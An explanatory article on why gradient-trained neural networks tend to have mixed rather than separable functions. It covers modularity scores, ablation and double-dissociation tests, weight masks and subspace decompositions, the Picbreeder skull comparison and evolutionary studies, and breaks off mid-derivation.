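# Why gradient descent tends to mix the functions of a neural network's parts

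## What does it mean for a network's functions to be separate?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set from examples during training. A single network usually does several jobs. For example, a network that steers a car has to find the edges of the road and judge how far away the other cars are. A network's functions are separate if an engineer can damage or change one of them and leave the rest working as before, and mixed if several of them depend on the same parts. Researchers study this question under the name "modularity", but some use the word for the pattern of a network's wiring and others for what the parts do.

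### A network with two outputs

Take a very small network that receives two numbers, a temperature $t$ and a humidity $m$. Output A should show the temperature and output B the humidity. Between inputs and outputs sit two units. A unit is a single number that the network computes, here a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$h_1 = w_1 t + w_2 m, \qquad h_2 = w_3 t + w_4 m$$

Each output is in turn a weighted sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The multipliers are the weights. (Practical networks also pass each unit's value through a nonlinear function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. The example leaves that step out to keep the arithmetic short.)

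The weights start at random. Training compares the outputs with the right answers and condenses the errors into one number, the loss, for instance $L = e_A^2 + e_B^2$, where $e_A$ is the amount by which output A is too high and $e_B$ the same for B. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes: for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats with new examples. Backpropagation is the method that computes all the slopes in one sweep from the outputs back to the inputs, using the chain rule of calculus. For the weight $w_1$, which joins the temperature to $h_1$, the slope comes out as

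$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = 2\,(a\,e_A + b\,e_B)\,t$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights from $h_1$ to the two outputs. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $t$ all equal 1, output A is 0.5 too high and output B is 0.2 too low. The slope is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight falls by 0.06. Both errors have gone into a single correction, and nothing in the sum assigns the weight to one function or the other.

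Training is end-to-end when it adjusts every part in this way to reduce a single loss measured at the output. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, defines it as gradient-based learning applied to a system as a whole, which requires that slopes can be computed for every module. *Putting An End to End-to-End* (2019) describes this as the typical way to train modern deep networks. Glasmachers imagines an agent assembled from modules for vision, language, memory, planning and motor control. The designer intends a role for each module, but the training procedure doesn't specify those roles, so nothing forces a module to learn its intended role and nothing else.

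### Why designers want separate functions

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) describes modular design as dividing a complex problem among subsystems that people can analyse, debug and recombine independently. In Glasmachers's imagined agent, modular design would let an engineer test the planner by itself when plans go wrong, or swap in a better vision module without retraining the rest. She could also delete an unwanted function and be fairly confident that she had deleted nothing else.

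Separation also helps with learning, because later training on one function cannot overwrite another that uses a disjoint set of weights. Such overwriting is called catastrophic interference. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) also makes a case for recombining functions. Suppose a network must compute both $a \times b$ and $(c+d) \times e$. If one multiplier served both expressions, every example of either would train it, and it could handle $a \times b$ over a wider range of numbers than the examples of $a \times b$ cover. Separation alone does not ensure this, since a network might learn multiplication twice, in two separate multipliers. The paper therefore tests for specialisation (different modules for different functions) and reuse (the same module for the same function) as two distinct properties.

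### Wiring and function

A network is structurally modular if its connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. Functional separation depends instead on what happens when someone intervenes on the network. Two small constructions show why neither property implies the other.

We can make a second copy of the weather network, feed both copies the same inputs, and average their outputs. The hidden units of one copy aren't connected to those of the other, so they form two groups with completely separate wiring. But each group computes both temperature and humidity, so switching off either one damages both outputs.

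Conversely, functions can be separate even when the wiring is entangled. Suppose unit $p$ carries the temperature straight to output A, and unit $q$ carries the humidity. Two further units compute $q + p$ and $q - p$, and output B is their average, which is just $q$. Unit $p$ is connected to both of these units as strongly as $q$ is, but its contributions always cancel, so switching $p$ off or doubling it does not change output B.

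Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found only weak specialisation in trained networks whose wiring was strongly modular. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also warns that building a network from separate modules does not guarantee that the modules will have meaningful roles.

### Scoring the wiring

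The usual score for structural modularity, $Q$, comes from the general study of networks, social and biological ones included. A plain count of the connections between groups will not do, as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains: put every node into one group and the count is zero, which is optimal and worthless. $Q$ instead compares the connections inside groups with the number that chance would put there. In the notation of *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*,

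$$Q = \sum_g \left(e_{gg} - a_g^2\right)$$

where $e_{gg}$ is the fraction of all connections that run inside group $g$, and $a_g$ is the fraction of connection ends that attach to the group's nodes. If the ends paired up at random, about $a_g^2$ of the connections would fall inside. A score of 0 therefore means no more grouping than chance, and 1 is the ceiling for any network. With only two groups of equal size the ceiling is 0.5.

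The score is easy to work out for two equal groups with every possible connection inside them and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them. Each group has half the connection ends, so chance would put half of all connections inside the groups. The actual fraction is $1/(1+p)$. Hence

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

which is the formula that Béna and Goodman use for their networks. With a tenth of the cross-connections present, $Q$ is already 0.41 out of a possible 0.5.

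When the groups are not known beforehand and a program searches for the division with the highest score, that division can score well above zero even in a random network. *Comparing community structure identification* gives the example of random networks with 128 nodes and 1,024 links, whose best division scores 0.208. A raw $Q$ therefore means little without a random network to compare it with. A trained neural network is also not quite a graph. Nearly every weight in a fully connected layer differs from zero, so the analyst has to decide how to turn weights of various sizes and signs into connections. A procedure that ignores signs would miss the cancellation in the construction above.

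Researchers can also compute $Q$ on the units' activity. Lange and colleagues link units by how similar they are, then look for groups. They measure similarity either "upstream", by how the units respond to changes in the input, or "downstream", by how changes in the units affect the output or the loss. The two kinds of measure agreed little on which units belonged together, which suggests that "the function of a unit" does not yet have a single clear definition. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, saw groups form in the correlations between units' activity earlier in training than in the weights.

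### Testing function by intervention

Correlated activity shows that units vary together, but an experimenter has to remove units to show that a function depends on them.

Ablation is the plainest way: set some units to zero, run the network, and see which functions suffer. A single ablation can mislead. Suppose the weather network has settled on $h_1 = t + m$ and $h_2 = m$, with output A computed as $h_1 - h_2$ and output B as $h_2$. Removing $h_1$ ruins the temperature and leaves the humidity intact, which looks like a clean separation. Removing $h_2$ ruins both. The standard of proof, borrowed from the study of brain injuries, is therefore double dissociation: removing one part harms only function A, and removing another part harms only function B. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn it into an index:

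$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{sel}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{col}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{col}}),\ 0\big)$$

Each $\Delta^{\mathrm{sel}}$ is the drop in accuracy on the function that an ablation targets, and each $\Delta^{\mathrm{col}}$ is the collateral drop on the other function. The index is the smaller targeted drop minus the larger collateral drop, so one good ablation cannot make up for a bad one. If the targeted drops are 60 and 50 percentage points and the collateral drops are 10 and 5, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Even a high index is not conclusive, because Béna and Goodman point to work showing that experiments that lesion one part at a time can misattribute causes, even when they find a double dissociation. Redundancy is one obvious way this can happen, since a function with two copies survives the loss of either one.

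Csordás and colleagues use learned weight masks, which work on individual weights. They mask weights rather than units because, they argue, a unit may be little more than a wire, carrying different functions at different times while the weights on either side of it do different work for each. They first freeze the weights $w_i$ of a trained network. Each weight gets a switch $b_i$, either 0 or 1, and the network runs with $w_i b_i$ in place of $w_i$. Each switch starts with a 0.9 probability of being on. Gradient descent then adjusts these probabilities on a single subtask, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply, while a penalty pushes every probability down. Weights that addition does not need are switched off, and the remaining weights make up the addition module. The switches have to be all-or-nothing because a mask that could scale weights might build a new function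 instead of finding an existing one.

The experimenter next tests the masked network on both subtasks. If it still adds but no longer multiplies, the surviving weights serve addition and are not enough for multiplication. To learn whether they serve only addition, she inverts the mask, deleting the addition weights and keeping all the others, and checks whether the network can still multiply. Inversion is informative only where the two sets of weights are entirely disjoint. She can also measure the overlap between the two masks, either as a share of all the weights that either function uses or as a share of the smaller set. If addition uses 100 weights, all of them among the 400 that multiplication uses, the overlap is 25% by the first measure and 100% by the second. Csordás and colleagues trust the changes in performance more, since nobody knows how much overlap to expect in a good solution.

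Training a mask is a search that can find subnetworks that perform well even in a network of random, untrained weights, so a mask result is weak evidence without a control for this. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, raised this problem about their own use of masks and checked that masks did substantially better on trained networks than on random ones.

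### Separate units, separate directions

All of this leaves open what a "part" is. It is natural to think of a set of units, but consider another solution to the weather problem:

$$h_1 = t + m, \qquad h_2 = t - m, \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2), \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - h_2)$$

The network's outputs are exactly right. Each unit contributes equally to both functions, so removing either one ruins both outputs. Measured by unit ablation, this network is as mixed as it could be.

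The hidden activity can be plotted as a point on a plane, with $h_1$ along one axis and $h_2$ along the other. A change in temperature moves the point along one diagonal, and a change in humidity moves it along the other. The diagonals are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis that carries only temperature and another that carries only humidity. Removing the variation along the first diagonal destroys output A and leaves B exact, and removing it along the second does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though no single unit is specialised. The functions occupy separate subspaces, meaning sets of directions in the network's activity, which happen not to line up with the units.

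Saha and colleagues build their definitions on this observation. They look for a matrix $T$ that re-expresses the activity $h$ of a layer as $z = Th$, with one block of coordinates for function A, another for function B and a remainder for everything else. To ablate a function they compute $z$, set its block to zero and map the result back with $T^{-1}$. How separate the functions are depends on how much freedom $T$ needs:

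- **Separate units.** $T$ may only reorder the units, so each function must have units of its own.
- **Separate subspaces after a rotation.** $T$ may turn the axes but must preserve all lengths and angles ($T^\top T = I$), so the functions must occupy perpendicular directions.
- **Separate subspaces after a general invertible linear map.** $T$ may also stretch and skew the space, within a limit, so the functions need only occupy different directions.

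Every reordering counts as a rotation in this sense, and every rotation is an invertible map, so a network that passes a stricter test also passes the looser ones. The solution with $h_1 = t + m$ and $h_2 = m$ passes only the loosest test. Temperature moves the activity along the horizontal axis, and humidity moves it along a diagonal 45 degrees from that axis. No rotation can make these directions perpendicular, but the invertible map $z_1 = h_1 - h_2$, $z_2 = h_2$ recovers temperature and humidity exactly.

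Without the limit on stretching, a map could separate two directions that almost coincide by magnifying the tiny difference between them, along with the noise. Saha and colleagues therefore cap the condition number of $T$, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its least. For the skewed solution, that ratio is about 2.6. If humidity's direction rose only one part in a hundred above temperature's, the ratio would be about 200. A flexible map also makes it easier to fit an accidental pattern, so Saha and colleagues run the ablations on data they didn't use to find $T$.

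If a function has its own units, a designer can remove it by deleting them. If it has its own subspace instead, she must first find the right map and then intervene through it. Further training also affects perpendicular and skewed directions differently. In the perpendicular solution, a gradient step on the temperature error alone leaves the humidity output unchanged, whereas in the skewed solution the step that lowers a temperature reading raises the humidity reading. The perpendicular solution protects the humidity output for only one step, because that step also changes the weights from the units to output A, and the directions through which the two outputs read the units are then generally no longer perpendicular.

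## Are the functions of trained networks mixed, and is gradient descent the cause?

Networks trained by gradient descent often have functions that are more separable than they appear from single units. Gradient descent also tends to build the same function twice when one copy would be enough. Evolving networks towards one fixed goal also mixes their functions, so gradient descent can't be the whole explanation. Most of the evidence comes from small networks on artificial tasks, because experimenters know in advance which functions to look for in them.

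### Two functions, or one function twice

Csordás and colleagues used their weight masks to test whether different functions use different weights, and whether a function that occurs twice uses the same weights both times. They arranged the inputs and outputs of each test to make the result they were looking for less likely.

In the test of separation, the network received two two-digit numbers and a flag for "add" or "multiply", and had to give the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, which favours shared weights. Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, and an LSTM, a recurrent network whose units also receive activity from earlier time steps. In both, the masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the first and last layers than in between. Multiplication used 3.8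 times as many weights as addition, so even if it used all of addition's weights, the shared weights would make up only 1/3.8, or 26%, of all the weights in use.

When only its addition weights were kept, the feedforward network tended to add even when the flag indicated multiplication. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations were probably more intertwined. Csordás and colleagues see some bias towards separation in these results, though perhaps too little to stop later training on one operation from damaging the other.

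In the test of reuse, the network received four numbers and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$. Each sum had its own input and output units, but one adder could compute both. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, with the other pair's inputs set to zero, because it couldn't share an adder if it had to compute both sums in a single pass. After training the masks, the experimenters deleted the weights for one sum and measured accuracy on both. A random guess would be right 1% of the time.

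| Weights removed | Feedforward, $a+b$ | Feedforward, $c+d$ | LSTM, $a+b$ | LSTM, $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice. These figures give a double-dissociation index of 0.71 for the feedforward network and 0.97 for the LSTM. Both values indicate high separation, although the two "functions" are both addition. A designer who wanted to correct a fault in addition would have to find and correct it in both places.

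Csordás and colleagues found a similar result with a series of related tasks. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits after a different fixed shuffle of the pixels, so a new first layer could undo the shuffle and the network could reuse all its later layers. The researchers froze the weights that each task used and gave every new task a fresh first layer, but new tasks reused few of the old weights until the free ones ran out. The researchers could force sharing by starting the masks with a probability of about 0.88 for weights already in use and 0.27 for free ones, but a designer can only do this if she already knows which tasks should share weights.

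They suggest this may happen because routing is hard to learn. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and carry each result to the right output. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry a signal also transform it, and training rarely finds weights that move a signal without changing its format. Whether two computations share weights then depends more on where their inputs and outputs lie than on how alike the computations are.

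Csordás and colleagues also tried SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into moves. They first trained networks on the full range of commands, then trained masks on a set in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other verbs appeared in combinations. The masked networks did badly on combinations with "jump", and in the LSTM the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move. Csordás and colleagues infer that the networks used special weights for particular combinations rather than one general rule. This inference is less secure than the one from double addition, because the mask penalty favours the smallest subnetwork that fits the mask's examples and so could have cut a general mechanism down to a special case.

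Image classifiers, which supposedly rely on shared features, also had weights exclusive to single classes. When a mask's training data left out one class of image, the masked network lost much of its accuracy on that class and little on the others. Without the weights for "airplane", it tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

### Eleven tasks in one recurrent network

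Saha and colleagues examined the activity of units instead of the weights, in a kind of network that earlier researchers had judged to lack modules. Each network had 256 recurrent units and learned 11 tasks like those psychologists use to study perception and memory. They mainly compared two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger.

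They trained two versions that differed in the nonlinear function applied to each unit. Softplus turns large negative numbers into nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Both versions exceeded 95% accuracy on all 11 tasks. To see which units favoured which task, Saha and colleagues computed for each unit

$$\mathrm{FTV} = \frac{V_A - V_B}{V_A + V_B}$$

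where $V_A$ is the variance of the unit's activity across trials of task A, and $V_B$ the same for task B. A unit that varies only during task A scores 1, and one that varies only during task B scores −1. Counting a unit as specialised when its score lies beyond 0.5 in either direction, they found 74% of units specialised in the softplus network and 30% in the tanh network. Ablation then gave these double-dissociation scores:

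| Parts removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, even a search for the best possible assignment of units reached a score of only 0.08, so a designer who looked at single units would call the network fully mixed. But with the right linear map, the designer could damage either function and spare much of the other, although a score of 0.47 is still well short of clean separation.

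The tasks and the gradient-based training procedure were the same for both columns. Only the nonlinear function differed, yet the score for units went from 0.59 to 0.00. Gradient descent alone therefore does not determine how mixed the units will be.

Saha and colleagues tested three of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven tasks. In the other two pairs, the tasks overlap. Both include a plain comparison of two stimuli, paired in one case with the same comparison with a delay between the stimuli, and in the other with a comparison in which a cue indicates which stimuli to attend to. Even with the most favourable settings of the linear map, these two pairs scored at most 0.052 in the softplus network and 0.002 in the tanh network.

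Such low scores don't necessarily mean that the functions are mixed. Double dissociation is a good test for functions that have nothing in common, but it works poorly for functions that should share a part. Suppose an engineer built the delayed comparison by hand from a comparator and a separate memory. Removing the memory would harm only the delayed task, but no removal could harm only the plain task, because the delayed task needs everything the plain one needs. The index would therefore be zero even though the parts are separate, whereas it is high for a network with two needless adders.

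### What a trained decomposition can prove

Saha and colleagues train the linear map so that one block of coordinates is enough for task A and another is enough for task B. A sceptic may suspect that, with a flexible enough map, one would find a separation in anything.

The test used ten tanh networks that receive noisy motion and noisy colour together and must report whichever one a context signal indicates. Units and rotations scored near zero at every subspace size tried, while a general linear map with 15 dimensions for each function scored 0.277. Removing the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and left accuracy on colour nearly intact, and removing the colour subspace did the reverse.

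For each network, they also tried 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the learned map but random orientations. These averaged 0.0009, against 0.261 for the learned maps. They then trained five more maps for each network with the correct answers shuffled among the trials, and these averaged 0.010. The learned maps must therefore depend on something in the networks, since flexibility alone did not produce the separation.

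In the same networks, a single direction in the activity predicted the strength of the motion well, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 (1 would be perfect prediction). But removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The ablation was needed to show that the networks' decisions didn't depend on this direction, even though it carried information about the motion.

A high score is therefore evidence that some linear map lets someone damage one function and largely spare the other, on trials that weren't used to fit the map. The size of the score is less certain, because Saha and colleagues repeatedly computed a stand-in for the index during training and kept the version of the map that did best on it, which favours high scores. Low scores are also uncertain, because the search can miss better maps. Every rotation is a linear map, so a perfect search over linear maps would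 score at least as high as one over rotations. The softplus network scored 0.70 with linear maps and 0.73 with rotations, so the search over linear maps missed a better map in that case and may have missed others.

The evidence from large pretrained models is less direct. Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for an image's content and its artistic style in Swin-Base, an image classifier. After a general linear map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style about 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. When the map could only reorder units, the ratio was 1.1. They got broadly similar results for grammar and meaning in language models. These tests show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but Saha and colleagues didn't remove a subspace to check what the model could no longer do, which they name as the natural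 next step.

There is a theoretical reason to expect subspaces like these when functions are independent. Suppose a network has to keep track of five separate things, and a description of each takes three numbers. A table of all joint combinations needs $3^5 = 243$ numbers. If the five things are independent, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that a linear map can compress the joint description without loss into five perpendicular subspaces. Each subspace needs only two dimensions, because the three numbers (probabilities, for example) have a fixed total. The general comparison is between

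$$\prod_{n=1}^N \dim(\mathcal{S}_n) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^N \big(\dim(\mathcal{S}_n) - 1\big)$$

dimensions, or 243 and 10 in the example. A separated representation is thus available and far more compact. The algebra does not say whether training will find it, and the compression stops being lossless when the parts are no longer independent.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

To test whether the search method causes the mixing, it helps to compare two networks that behave identically but came from different kinds of search. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found such pairs on Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 images, picked the ones they liked, and got a new set of mutated offspring. They could also continue from any picture that someone else had published. They had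 no overall target, and over many generations they bred recognisable butterflies, apples and skulls.

A small neural network generated each picture. For every pixel, it took the coordinates and the distance from the centre as inputs and returned a colour. The networks started small and grew, as breeding changed their weights and occasionally added units and connections. Because the inputs are positions on a plane, the activity of any single unit can also be shown as a picture, so a researcher can look at every step of the computation.

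Kumar and colleagues took the network that draws a skull and rewrote it in a standard layered form that computes the same function. They then built a second network with the same layers but random initial weights, and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The two output images look identical.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the gradient-trained network, the units show irregular, finely detailed patchworks that do not resemble a skull, and the left and right sides match only at the final output.

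Kumar and colleagues next varied one weight at a time to see how the image changed. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and another makes it wink. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight distorts the image and nearly always breaks its symmetry. Similarly, in an evolved network that draws an apple, one weight swings the stem without changing the fruit. In the gradient-trained apple network, weights that change the size of the fruit also change the stem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* makes the general point in terms of causal models, where two representations can match on everything observed so far and still differ after an intervention.

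Kumar and colleagues generalize from these cases to the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which says that networks trained towards a specific objective, typically by gradient descent, tend to have representations that are both fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured when the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, as when it draws the left and right halves of a skull separately. This is the failure of reuse that Csordás and colleagues found in double addition. A representation is entangled, or mixed, when things that should vary independently affect each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that these faults are largely invisible in a network's outputs on ordinary data.

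Kumar and colleagues suspect the same of large language models, though the evidence is weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but its correct answers could come from one counting procedure or from several that all work. Studies of the inside of models are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which had learned many narrow rules about particular squares instead of the few general ones a human player would use.

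### Could the skull be there in another basis?

The gradient-trained skull network might be well organised along directions that don't line up with single units, as the rotated weather network is. Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They first applied principal component analysis to each layer. This method rotates the axes so that the first captures as much of the variation in activity as possible, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The patterns along the new axes looked slightly more orderly than those of the units, but much less orderly than those in the evolved network.

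They then picked a random column of a layer's weight matrix and moved it along a random vector, which amounts to varying a single weight after randomly rotating the axes. The evolved network still produced coherent, symmetrical variations, and the gradient-trained one still produced distortions.

These checks show that the two networks differ whether or not we look at single units, but they don't rule out hidden order in the gradient-trained network. Principal components pick out the directions of greatest variance, which may not correspond to separate functions. Random directions are also unlikely to find a particular subspace. In the motion and colour networks of Saha and colleagues, random maps scored about 0.001, while a trained map scored 0.26. No rotation revealed the separation in those networks, but a map that could also stretch and skew did. A more thorough test would be to train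 such a map on the skull network, with the eyes and the mouth as the two functions.

### What else differed between the two networks

The comparison covers three pictures, and Kumar and colleagues judged the networks' internals by eye. They illustrated each method with weight changes chosen to show it at its best, and published the complete set so that readers could check the selection.

The architecture also complicates the comparison. The gradient-trained network took its layers and nonlinear functions from the evolved one, so gradient descent had to work in a layout that had grown around a solution found by evolution. When Kumar and colleagues tried to train the original, sparser layout, all three attempts got stuck before reproducing the skull. The layered version has room for every connection between neighbouring layers, while the evolved solution leaves at zero all the connections it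 never grew. The two networks therefore differ in sparsity as well as in search method, and sparsity could explain some of the evolved network's tidiness. The unusual mixture of nonlinear functions is a less likely cause, since ordinary networks with a single standard function (ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero) also came out disorganised.

Human selection matters too. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe Picbreeder as favouring networks whose weights, when perturbed, give varied pictures that people find compelling. Visitors chose among mutated offspring, so a network whose mutations gave only noise would leave few descendants. Varying a weight and looking for a sensible picture is therefore close to how the evolved networks had been selected for generations. Gradient descent did not select for this, because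 the loss measured only the match to one image.

The two networks also have different histories. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before any picture looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. The gradient-trained network was trained directly on the final image. Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery may matter more than the method of changing the weights, and they say that gradient descent need not always produce such representations.

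### Tests since the skull

Later experiments support this last caution, although they come partly from the same researchers. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, repeated the comparison with the Picbreeder butterfly and then changed the loss. They trained one network to draw the butterfly and also to make its activity easy to rebuild for a second network, which learned to compress and rebuild that activity. The picture stayed nearly the same, and the patterns inside the first network became more regular and matched the butterfly's symmetry more closely. So gradient descent can reach tidier solutions in this setting without a human breeder, if the loss favours them.

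Sheppard and colleagues also used the method to train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on division modulo 97. Under ordinary training, the network fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve problems it had not seen, a delay known as grokking. In the median run, the extra loss cut the number of steps about twelvefold. This result concerns generalisation and doesn't show that functions became separate, because a rotation can spread two functions over all the units without making the activity much harder to compress.

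Lehman and Stanley asked whether better-organised networks forget less. Their simplest case is the function $y=|x|$, which a designer can build as

$$y = k\,\big(\max(x,0) + \max(-x,0)\big)$$

with $k=1$. The single weight $k$ sets the slope on both sides. Lehman and Stanley train a network on positive inputs only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original one, and repeat the cycle many times. Afterwards they measure the error on negative inputs. If only $k$ moves, the left side follows the right and returns with it. Networks that had learned the function from scratch forgot substantially more than hand-built ones. Picbreeder networks likewise forgot less than gradient-trained copies of the same images.

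The test is better at detecting entanglement than fracture. If the two sides have separate weights, as in $k_1\max(x,0) + k_2\max(-x,0)$, training on positive inputs never changes $k_2$, because $\max(-x,0)$ is zero there. This network is fractured, since it represents the slope twice, but it forgets nothing. The networks that do forget must share weights between the two sides in some less orderly way.

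Lehman and Stanley also found that a training loss that copies the organisation of a good network into a fresh one reduced forgetting, so gradient descent can learn such an organisation when the loss specifies it. But gradient descent could also destroy the organisation. If the new slope was too far from the old one, training broke the symmetry, even though a single change to $k$ would have been enough.

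### Evolution towards fixed and changing goals

Evolution towards a fixed goal generally doesn't produce separate functions either, which suggests that gradient descent isn't the only cause of mixing. Kumar and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular Picbreeder images, with no human choosing along the way. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. Size is only an indirect sign of disorganisation, but unlike the skull comparison, this experiment changed the goal while keeping the algorithm the same.

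Kashtan and Alon, in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), had made a similar comparison with simulated logic circuits and small neural networks. Evolution towards one fixed goal produced highly non-modular wiring. They then switched repeatedly between goals that combined the same subproblems in different ways. Write XOR for the operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One goal was

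$$(x \;\mathrm{XOR}\; y)\;\mathrm{AND}\;(z \;\mathrm{XOR}\; w)$$

and the other had OR in place of AND. A circuit with one module for each XOR can pass from the first goal to the second by changing only the part that combines them. A circuit that has merged everything may need changes throughout. Under switching goals, modular circuits evolved, and they adapted quickly after each switch.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved modular networks without changing the goal. The networks had to classify the patterns on the left and right halves of a tiny artificial retina and combine the two results. Selection for performance alone produced networks with little modularity. When selection also favoured fewer or shorter connections, the networks became significantly more modular and adapted faster to new tasks. Connections between the two halves contribute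 little before the final step, so they can be removed with little loss of performance.

Both studies rely mainly on the modularity of the wiring, which is weaker evidence of separate functions than ablation would be. Even so, they attribute mixing to what the search rewards. If a modular network and a non-modular one perform equally well on a fixed task, they have equal fitness, and under gradient descent they have equal loss. The modular network gains an advantage when goals change over time or connections are penalized.

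Gradient training can include a connection cost as a penalty on the weights, but changing goals are harder to carry over from evolution. An evolving population contains many variants, and after each switch the lineages that adapt fastest take over. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network to reduce its current loss, so there are no competing variants to select for being easier to adapt. Two of the gradient-descent experiments above resemble Kashtan and Alon's design, and in neither did a change of goal produce the tidy solution. The shuffled-digit tasks of Csordás and colleagues shared nearly everything, yet the network relearned much of it each time. However, the old weights were frozen, so the network could not reorganise what it had already learned. Lehman and Stanley's cycles alternated between two related slopes, and the networks that began disorganised kept forgetting. But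 those cycles used only half of the inputs, so the loss never rewarded a network for treating the two sides alike.

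## Why does gradient descent not prefer separate solutions?

Separate and mixed networks can have equal loss, and in linear networks, whose units have no nonlinear function, gradient descent provably doesn't favor separate solutions. Practical networks differ in having nonlinear units and often in the rule that turns slopes into steps. Both differences make individual units matter, but neither reliably gives each function its own units.

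### How an error reaches units that belong to another function

Let $w_{ji}$ be the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_{kj}$ the weight from that unit to output $k$. The unit forms the sum $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i$ and passes on $h_j = \varphi(z_j)$, where $\varphi$ is its nonlinear function. Write $e_k$ for the amount by which output $k$ is too high, and take the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k e_k^2$. (The half only removes the factor of 2 that appeared in the weather example.)

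Raise $w_{ji}$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. The unit's value rises by $\varphi'(z_j)\,x_i\,\delta$, where $\varphi'$ is the slope of $\varphi$. Output $k$ rises by $v_{kj}$ times as much, and that adds $e_k$ times the rise to the loss. Summing over the outputs gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ji}} = \Big(\sum_k v_{kj}\,e_k\Big)\,\varphi'(z_j)\,x_i$$

For each training example, the bracket is a single number shared by all of the unit's incoming weights. As in the weather example, it adds up the errors of every output the unit feeds. If the unit feeds A and B with weights of 1, and A is 0.5 too high while B is 0.5 too low, the bracket is zero, so the incoming weights don't change even though both outputs are wrong.

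If the unit feeds only A, then $v_{Bj} = 0$ and B's error drops out of the bracket. A designer might therefore hope to keep two functions apart by setting all the cross-connections to zero before training. But a cross-connection has a slope of its own:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{Bj}} = e_B\,h_j$$

This slope does not vanish when $v_{Bj}$ is zero. Averaged over the training examples, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the cross-connection by

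$$\Delta v_{Bj} = -\eta\,\langle e_B\,h_j\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the average. The weight moves whenever the unit's activity correlates with the other function's error, which is common when both functions learn from the same data. If $e_B$ and $h_j$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, the average product is their correlation. With a correlation of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes the cross-connection from 0 to −0.03. From the second step on, B's error also enters the bracket for the unit's incoming weights, with a factor of −0.03 at first.

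Gradient descent can connect two parts of a network that are separate only because the weights between them are zero. It updates those weights like any others, so a designer who wants to keep the parts separate has to remove the connections or block their gradients.

The cross-connection stays at zero if output B is exact on every example, because the error $e_B$ is then zero. So training stops at a separate solution if it reaches one, but it also stops at a mixed solution that fits the data equally well.

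### Rotating a network without changing its outputs

Take the weather network again and rescale the temperature $t$ and humidity $m$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Assume that they are independent and that the network only has to copy them to its two outputs. In the separate solution, unit 1 carries $t$ and unit 2 carries $m$, so both weight matrices are the identity:

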